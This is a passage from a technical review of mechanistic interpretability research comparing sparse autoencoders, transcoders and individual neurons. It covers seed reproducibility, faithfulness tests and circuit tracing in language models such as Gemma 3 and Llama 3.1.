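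Another weakness of the editing score is that an edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because it would change none of the intended facts but preserve all the others. In Llama 3 8B, one JumpReLU SAE with a fixed decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in another direction, so it can move substantially towards a real feature. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681.

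Retraining this baseline with a different random seed might show that its decoder vectors have stayed close to their random starts, although Korznikov and colleagues didn't try it. The usual scores don't reveal this. Early in the training of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had already reached 0.80, against an eventual 0.86, while most decoder vectors were still close to their random starts. Suppose two latents from different runs of the baseline start at right angles, and each moves as far towards the same feature as the 0.8 limit allows. Their cosine similarity would be only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), so Paulo and Belrose's test would count them as different.

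They found that handicapped TopK SAEs were also competitive on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real models. This doesn't follow, because if the benchmarks can't distinguish learned features from random ones, close scores don't show how many real features the fully trained TopK SAE recovered.

### A language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina then built a language model to provide the missing answer. Their *Sparse Transformer* has five layers and learned from the simple stories in TinyStories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width of the model's 256-dimensional activation vectors, but only eight can be active on any token:

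MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Each neuron has a key, its row of V_in, and a value, its column of V_out. Every MLP output is therefore a sum of eight value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. An SAE or transcoder is meant to find this kind of description, and here the weights contain the correct one.

The neurons also seem to be meaningful units. Their average explanation score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 for one with the same number of neurons. The researchers examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific pattern for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

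Small groups of neurons could also account for particular predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Leaving only 11 neurons active kept about 95% of that probability, and removing only those 11 reduced it to a fifth. Over 16 prompts, the median number of neurons needed to keep 95% of the original probability was 12, though for one prompt even 50 weren't enough.

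### Transcoders and SAEs on the same layer

The main test used the MLP in the model's third layer (layer 2, counting from zero). The researchers trained an SAE to reconstruct the MLP's output and a transcoder to predict that output from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 latents and k = 8, matching the real MLP. The researchers measured mean maximum cosine similarity, here the cosine similarity between each neuron's value vector and the closest decoder vector, averaged over all neurons.

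The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. By chance, the best of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.24, so the transcoder was about twice as far above chance as the SAE. The transcoder also reconstructed the output better, with a normalized squared error of 0.010 compared with 0.038.

This result is striking because the setup favored the SAE. Every output was a sparse, non-negative sum of vectors from a fixed list, and the SAE had exactly enough latents to store that list. The transcoder was also at its usual disadvantage because it never received its target as input.

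The researchers repeated the comparison with other sparsity rules, using three seeds for each:

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity | Transcoder error | SAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.0237 | 0.0681 |
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.0094 | 0.0358 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.0068 | 0.0247 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.0099 | 0.0451 |
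| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.0361 | 0.0528 |

The transcoder did better every time, and the similarity scores varied by only about 0.0002 between seeds. But an average can be this steady even if different runs recover different neurons. A direct test of whether stable features are correct would check whether the latents that recur across seeds are also the ones that match neurons.

### Why the SAE recovered less

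*Sparse Transformer* attributes the gap to what each method has to reproduce. An SAE can reconstruct a layer's outputs using directions that the layer itself doesn't use. A transcoder has to reproduce how the layer responds to its inputs, which should rule out many of those directions.

The SAE's worse reconstruction can't account for the whole gap, because transcoders also recovered more in two comparisons in the table where the errors were nearly equal. The transcoder with k = 4 and the SAE with k = 16 both had an error of about 0.024, and their similarities were 0.661 and 0.469. The Matryoshka transcoder and the TopK SAE with k = 8 both had an error of about 0.036, and their similarities were 0.559 and 0.464.

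The encoder may account for some of the difference, because the transcoder's encoder had an easier task. The real layer determines which neurons are active by multiplying its input by V_in, and a transcoder's encoder can do the same. An SAE's encoder has to identify eight vectors from their sum, and a single matrix multiplication may not be able to do that reliably, even with the correct decoder. With a different sparsity rule, the transcoder no longer has exactly the layer's form, but it can still learn the layer's keys.

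Fixing an SAE's decoder at the true value vectors and training only its encoder could separate these explanations. If the error stayed above the ordinary SAE's, the encoder would be preventing the SAE from benefiting from the correct dictionary. If the error fell below it, the correct dictionary would be the better solution, and ordinary training would have missed it.

The transcoder's keys were less accurate than its values, with an average similarity of 0.564 to the true keys. This matters for interpretation because researchers usually explain a latent by when it is active, which depends on its key. A latent with an inaccurate key could still be active on nearly the right tokens if the error lies in directions where the inputs hardly vary.

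### When transcoders learn the wrong mechanism

Having to imitate a computation doesn't guarantee the right units. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that takes the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The transcoder found these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one data point, with three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so that it made up 5% of the samples. The transcoder learned an extra latent for that point alone. The original layer has no matching neuron, but using one latent instead of three reduced the sparsity penalty.

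Ordinary text also contains many exact repeats, such as software licences. A latent for a repeated passage may be correct if the language model has also memorized the passage, but you can't tell from reconstruction error alone whether it has. In the toy model, Olah largely removed the false latent by also penalizing differences in how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

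Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained to follow the model's own steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a toy model that computes a logical formula in several steps. The transcoders could match the model's behaviour while replacing the chain of steps with several separate one-step paths, and common sparsity penalties can encourage this. An attribution graph built from such a transcoder would misrepresent how the model reached its answer, even though the answer shown would be correct.

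### From a sparse model to ordinary ones

The *Sparse Transformer* result is the best evidence so far that transcoders find a layer's units better than SAEs do, but it comes from one layer of one very small model. The three random seeds changed only the dictionaries, not the language model. The researchers expect a model this small to lack features for abstract reasoning and world knowledge. They released 35 language models with different combinations of width and sparsity but tested only one.

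This result comes from plain transcoders, so it may not apply to skip transcoders. The same model would be a good place to test skip transcoders, because its MLP has no separate linear path and the correct skip matrix is therefore zero. A nonzero learned matrix would show that the skip connection was computing part of what the neurons compute in the model.

Even the transcoder's recovery was far from complete. An average of 0.709 could mean that about 62% of neurons had an exact match and the rest had matches no better than chance, or that most neurons had a mediocre match. The average alone isn't enough to tell which is true, and the two cases justify very different levels of trust in a single latent.

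The biggest limitation is that the researchers built the model to be sparse. Each of its units is a single neuron with one key and one value, the same form as a transcoder latent. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found many latents that match neurons in ordinary models, but features in those models may be spread over many neurons, and recovering such features could be much harder.

For a second experiment in *Sparse Transformer*, the researchers trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192, which it did with a normalized error of 0.078. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and each sparse neuron was spread over about 20 dense ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time. The dense layer is much more like those of ordinary language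 models, but its original features are still known. Training SAEs and transcoders on it and comparing their latents with the 8,192 sparse neurons would show whether the transcoder keeps its advantage when features are in superposition.

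## Transcoder features and the model's own neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, a transcoder partly recovered the neurons of a layer designed to make them readable. In October 2026, Shabalin (a co-author of the 2025 paper that introduced skip transcoders) and Piotrowski reported that many transcoder latents in ordinary models, where most neurons are polysemantic, are also near copies of single neurons. These copies usually reappeared after retraining with a new seed and matched how the layer responds to its input. Most other latents in the main experiments did neither.

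They conclude that neurons are a better basis for interpretability than most researchers assume. The evidence about the copies is strong, but the evidence against the other latents is weaker because it depends heavily on the training method.

### Two input directions for each neuron

The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in the study have gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP has two rows of input weights instead of one:

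aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) · uᵢ, with gᵢ = w_gate · x and uᵢ = w_up · x

Here x is the layer's input, w_gate and w_up are the two rows for neuron i, and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron adds aᵢ times its output vector to the layer's output. A transcoder latent has only one encoder vector, so it isn't obvious what to compare that vector with.

Strong activations make this easier. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly a product, which can be rewritten as

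g · u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

As x points further along w_gate + w_up, the first square grows and the activation becomes strongly positive. As x points further along w_gate − w_up, the second square grows and the activation becomes strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski count these as two separate features of the neuron, with opposite output vectors. Each MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 of these features. For 300 neurons from three of the model's layers, the average direction of inputs that produced strong activations roughly matched the prediction. The approximation doesn't cover weak activations.

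A latent is a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match the input and output directions of the same neuron. The cut-off is a cosine similarity of 0.7 in some measurements and 0.6 in others. In most of the transcoders, latents with high similarity on both sides form a visibly separate group, so the category isn't just a result of the chosen cut-off. But the gap between this group and the other latents lies anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the transcoder.

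A latent's encoder and decoder both have to match a neuron for the neuron's activation to predict well when the latent is active. The researchers tested this on a sample of Gemma 3 4B latents whose decoders closely matched a neuron. When the encoder similarity was at least 0.85, ranking tokens by the neuron's activation typically put a token where the latent was active above one where it wasn't more than 99% of the time. When the similarity was between 0.3 and 0.5, the figure was about 61%, where chance is 50%. Even good matches weren't exact copies, because neuron features were typically active only about a third as often as their neurons.

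### How common neuron features are

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders for models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. In the second half of each model's layers, neuron features made up 4% to 31% of the latents but 14% to 59% of the activations (median 51%), counting one activation each time a latent is active on a token. Their share of activations is larger because they are active, on average, more than ten times as often as other latents.

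These are the figures for seven of the 13, with a cut-off of 0.7:

| Model | Share of latents, later half | Share of activations, earlier half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
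| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

(The Gemma rows are for the sparser of the available transcoders.)

In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost no activations in the earliest layers and for more than half from about the middle of the model, possibly because early neurons are more polysemantic and a transcoder gains less by copying them. But in two of the 13 transcoders, the average share is higher in the first half of the layers than in the second. Across all 13, the first-half average ranges from 10% to 46%.

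Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. They made up between 38% and 77% of the latents in the graphs in the last third of the layers, compared with at most 33% in the first third. A researcher who uses a transcoder to trace a circuit through the later layers may therefore be looking mostly at the model's own neurons.

### Retraining transcoders with a new seed

To test reproducibility, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders with k = 64 on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, in pairs that differed only in seed. They counted shared latents much as Paulo and Belrose did, with a cut-off of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder.

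| Latents in the dictionary | Shared between runs | Shared, as a percentage of the dictionary | Shared latents that are neuron features | Neuron features' share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 (78%) | 25.0% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 (74%) | 20.2% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 (67%) | 16.3% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 (62%) | 19.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 (48%) | 12.8% |

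Transcoders therefore depend on the seed much as SAEs do, and larger ones have less in common across seeds. The exception is neuron features, most of which recurred across seeds. In the smallest dictionary, 94% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 9% of the other latents. In the largest, the figures were 91% and about 1%.

A dictionary about 32 times as large had only a little over twice as many shared latents. The researchers point out that the 22,000 shared latents in the largest dictionary are close in number to the layer's 20,480 neuron directions. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, since fewer than half of the 22,000 are neuron features.

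They also trained two SAEs with 262,144 latents on the same MLP's output. For these, they compared both encoders and decoders with the neurons' output vectors and used a looser cut-off of 0.5. Of the latents that matched a neuron, 83% recurred in the other run, compared with 1.2% of the rest. About three-quarters of all recurring latents matched a neuron.

This may partly explain EleutherAI's original result, which also came from SAEs on an MLP's output. Many of the 42% of latents that its two Pythia SAEs shared may point along neurons' output vectors, and comparing those latents with the layer's neurons would test this. Neurons can only less directly explain the stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream, because the residual stream has no neurons of its own.

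### Why neuron features are less common in these runs

Neuron features account for at most 25% of activations in the retrained transcoders but over half in several of the released ones. The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference, because a released Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer, with about 262,000 latents, has a share of 64%, while the retrained one of that size has 20%.

The 64% figure uses a cut-off of 0.6 and the 20% figure uses 0.7, so some of the gap comes from the different cut-offs. TopK transcoders also contain more latents that nearly qualify, although Shabalin and Piotrowski don't measure how many.

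The training method also affects the share of activations that neuron features account for. In JumpReLU transcoders trained on the same layer with a second set of training code, that share was about 47% at every size tried, with a cut-off of 0.7. In TopK transcoders trained with the second code, it was about 29%. The two sets of code start from different weights. In the second, the starting encoder weights get smaller as the dictionary grows, and many latents without a matching neuron die out. In a JumpReLU transcoder with a million latents, 66% of the non-neuron latents ended up with almost no output weight, while every neuron feature remained in use. The main TopK code kept nearly all of its million latents in use, so the non-neuron latents took a larger share of the activations.

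However, TopK doesn't always lead to a low share. In one released TopK transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B, 65% of activations came from neuron features at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, with a cut-off of 0.6. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't have a full explanation for these differences. The share depends on how the transcoder was trained as well as on the model, so a figure of 50% for one transcoder doesn't mean that neurons account for half of what the layer does.

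### Comparing responses to small changes

A latent that has matching weights and recurs across seeds may still not take part in the layer's computation. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. A transcoder that imitates the layer's mechanism should respond to small input changes as the layer does.

Olah proposed this comparison in 2025. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term per active neuron, each formed from that neuron's input and output weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. The comparison therefore ignores differences that don't affect what the layer computes.

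The Jacobian of a transcoder without a skip connection is the sum of dᵢeᵢᵀ (decoder vector times encoder vector) over the active latents, the same low-rank matrix that motivated the skip. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between this matrix and the real layer's Jacobian, treating each matrix as one long vector. Because the transcoder's Jacobian is a sum, they could also calculate it separately for the neuron features and for the other latents.

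On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full Gemma Scope 2 transcoder's response to small changes had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also had a similarity of about 0.3, and all the other latents together had about 0.05. Results were much the same in the late layers of six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, for models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The other latents help reconstruct the layer's output, but they contribute very little to matching its response to small changes.

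The test isn't necessarily biased against latents that combine several neurons. Suppose n neurons are equally active, their input vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are their output vectors. A latent that copies one neuron and a latent whose encoder and decoder are spread evenly over all n neurons then both have a similarity of 1/√n with the layer's Jacobian. A faithful combination could therefore score as well as a copy, which makes the low score of the other latents more informative.

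The overall score of 0.3 is harder to interpret. Olah argues that a perfect match isn't desirable if the layer uses superposition. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one strong component for that feature and nine weak ones for other things those neurons help represent. A good transcoder would leave out the weak ones. This also complicates the comparison with neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only as many of the MLP's own neurons as the transcoder had active latents, the neurons matched the late-layer Jacobians better than the transcoder did, by 0.1 to 0.2. But neurons may reproduce some of the weak components automatically, even where those are side effects of superposition.

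The Jacobian also doesn't capture the effects of larger changes, including any that switch a latent on or off, so a latent could contribute little to it and still matter when a researcher intervenes on the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only this first-order faithfulness. Their comparison of neuron features with other latents covers only JumpReLU transcoders.

### Latents that stay near their random start

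Many of the other latents may depend on the seed because training hardly moved them. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the random starting weights of two TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents and compared them with the weights after 15,000 training steps. The encoders of neuron features ended up roughly perpendicular to their starting directions. The other latents' encoders still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, and many were above 0.8. Two random directions in this 2,560-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

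This limits how well two runs can agree, as it would for Korznikov and colleagues' nearly fixed decoders. If two latents start at right angles and each keeps a similarity of c with its own starting direction, their similarity to each other can't exceed 1 − c². At c = 0.48 the limit is 0.77, just above a matching cut-off of 0.7, and above about c = 0.55 a match is impossible. A large part of the dictionary therefore had little or no chance of recurring, whatever the latents had learned.

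Too little training may be part of the reason. These transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens, compared with 8 billion in EleutherAI's experiments, and they had far more latents than most of EleutherAI's dictionaries. In a JumpReLU transcoder of the same size, most of the latents still in use had turned a long way from their starting directions, including those that didn't match a neuron, so non-neuron latents don't always stay close to where they started.

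The researchers then initialized the encoders with neuron directions plus 10% random noise, instead of random directions. They initialized the decoders to zero and trained as before. The share of latents whose encoder directions had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster, and fewer latents died.

Encoders that stay near a random start could stay near a neuron for the same reason, so the 92% isn't evidence that the latents belong at neuron directions. The decoders are a better test because they started at zero. In a transcoder with k = 32, 69% of the latents still didn't qualify as neuron features, mostly because the decoder didn't match the neuron closely enough. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the training objective constrains the encoder less than the decoder. If so, a researcher could choose encoders that are easier to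 relate to neurons with little loss of accuracy.

### Using neurons instead of a transcoder

If so much of a transcoder's reproducible content is neurons, researchers might not need the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping only the strongest neuron activations on each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer, and setting the rest to zero. The MLP then has the same form as a sparse transcoder.

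On its own, this works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction error was larger than the variation in the output itself. They therefore added a small correction after the kept neurons:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

Here y is the output of the kept neurons, W_recon is a learned matrix that starts as the identity, and b is a learned offset. In several models, predictions with this correction were closer to the original ones than predictions with transcoders in place of the MLPs. The transcoders still reconstructed each layer's output much better, so much of their advantage in reconstruction may come from parts of the output that hardly affect the next token.

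The comparison is somewhat unfair to transcoders, because the correction was trained partly to preserve the model's predictions. Transcoders also improve on this measure when fine-tuned for it, as in Lindsey and colleagues' work on GPT-2, so a fair test would give both methods the same fine-tuning.

Neurons also did well at detecting known properties of a text. Averaged over 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron scored higher than the best single latent in all nine comparisons between a model's neurons and a dictionary's latents. In Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron averaged 0.877 and the best latent 0.849, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

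The main exception was pairs of words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". The researchers tested 1,500 common pairs. For each pair, they picked the neuron and the latent that best detected it, then looked at the passage that activated each one most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, that passage contained the pair for 75.6% of the latents and for none of the neurons. The neurons had still scored well on the classification task, so a good probing score doesn't mean that a unit represents the concept.

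Some transcoders capture word pairs better than others. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained with the Matryoshka method and 2.6% for a plain TopK one. It is also unclear whether the model treats each pair as a unit or the transcoder just benefits from storing common phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these features.

Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are only weakly active. In another test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages for each of two units and decided which unit an additional passage belonged to. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when all the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the passages came from the whole range. This helps explain why dictionaries have scored higher than neurons on interpretability in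 earlier studies, since a transcoder latent can stay inactive where its neuron has no clear meaning.

### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier in 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned whether tracing circuits requires a dictionary. They compared neurons with SAE latents on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". For each kind of unit, they looked for the smallest circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that preserves the model's preference for the correct verb.

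They judged a circuit C by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. M is the whole model, C is the model with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, and ∅ is the model with all units fixed in this way. A perfect circuit scores 1, and the rest of the model without the circuit should score 0.

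About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, making these circuits roughly as sparse as those made of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse partly because they used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Those entries are sums over all the neurons, and circuits built from them were about 100 times as large. A better method of estimating each unit's influence closed most of the remaining gap.

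Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known case study of cross-layer transcoders, in which a model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

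These interventions are good evidence that some individual neurons have a clear causal role. But the circuits are more complicated than the example suggests, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and left out the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The agreement experiment also used SAEs, so it doesn't show that neurons give circuits as compact as transcoders do. In a test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, attribution graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with 10 to 100 active units per token, though some TopK transcoders did no better than neurons.

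### Evidence that other latents matter

Shabalin and Piotrowski state in their summary of the main findings that only neuron features recur across seeds, but their own JumpReLU results contradict this. With 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred in a second run, but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 80% of the recurring latents matched no single neuron. They do not explain this group, which is the strongest evidence that a transcoder can find something reproducible beyond the neurons.

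Their experiment on arithmetic is also more favourable to the other latents than they suggest. Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that are important for addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder latents that write to the same part of the output space. They found 87. The decoders of 63 were closely aligned with one of the neurons, and those of the other 24 were not.

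| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| The 63 closely aligned latents | 75.2% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |

Removing the 24 less aligned latents alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers interpret them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 points. They seem to contain information that the model needs when the 63 aligned latents are removed.

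Other latents may represent combinations of neurons. In one case study, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active on the word, but none represented red alone. One also responded to words such as "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two latents that matched no single neuron and whose strongest activations were all on "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder of one of these latents, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. This is how a dictionary should resolve superposition, but it is only one example. On the same prompt, the graph from a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder contained only neuron features related to the three neurons.

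Broader evidence also suggests that latents depend on a few neurons. Across the latents of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, when a latent was active, the neuron with the closest weights was among the 128 most active neurons 63% of the time. At least one of the next three closest was among them 75% of the time. A given neuron would be among them by chance only about 1% of the time. Most latents in the dictionary aren't neuron features, so many of those latents are probably far from arbitrary, even if their exact directions vary between runs.

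The lack of a match can also reflect the difficulty of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary gated MLPs to imitate one of Gemma 3 4B's layers. Even an MLP with the same number of neurons as the layer reproduced only 73% of the layer's neurons at a cut-off of 0.7. An MLP with an eighth as many neurons still imitated the layer fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variation in its output, but reproduced only 0.9% of its neurons.

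### Skip connections and cross-layer transcoders

The study contains very little evidence about skip transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski identify only two of their transcoders as skip transcoders. They used both in the classification tasks but looked for neuron features in only one, the one for Llama 3.2 1B. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, with a cut-off of 0.6, neuron features made up 11.7% of the latents and 54.8% of the activations, so they can be common even with a skip connection. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report a seed or Jacobian test for either skip transcoder.

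Some of the Gemma results may also involve skip connections. McDougall and colleagues trained each transcoder in Gemma Scope 2 both with and without one, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't specify which version they used. Their formula for the transcoder's Jacobian has no skip term. If they used the versions with skips, the calculation left out W_skip, and including it would change the overall similarity of 0.3. The comparison between neuron features and other latents would still describe the latents, but not the whole transcoder.

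The doubts are more serious for cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model to show that they can skip the model's intermediate steps. An ordinary transcoder has to match each layer's real output after a single nonlinear step, and Olah notes that this limits how far its mechanism can depart from the model's.

Training favours such shortcuts because a latent can write to more layers with little or no loss of sparsity. With TopK, a latent that writes to several layers still counts as one active latent. Other versions penalize the length of the latent's combined decoder vector, which grows only by a factor of √n when the latent writes equally strongly to n layers instead of one. This penalty is often smaller than the total for n separate latents. The same study reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models,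 where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to very different accounts of the same behaviour.

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, they measured how much of the decoder weight went to later layers and how closely the encoder matched a neuron. The two measures were negatively correlated in every layer they tested, with coefficients between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't follow the model's own computation. But a latent that correctly represents a feature spread over several layers would also write to later layers and might match no single neuron. Intervening on the intermediate layers could distinguish the two explanations, since removing a step the model uses should change its answer even if the transcoder has no latent for that step.
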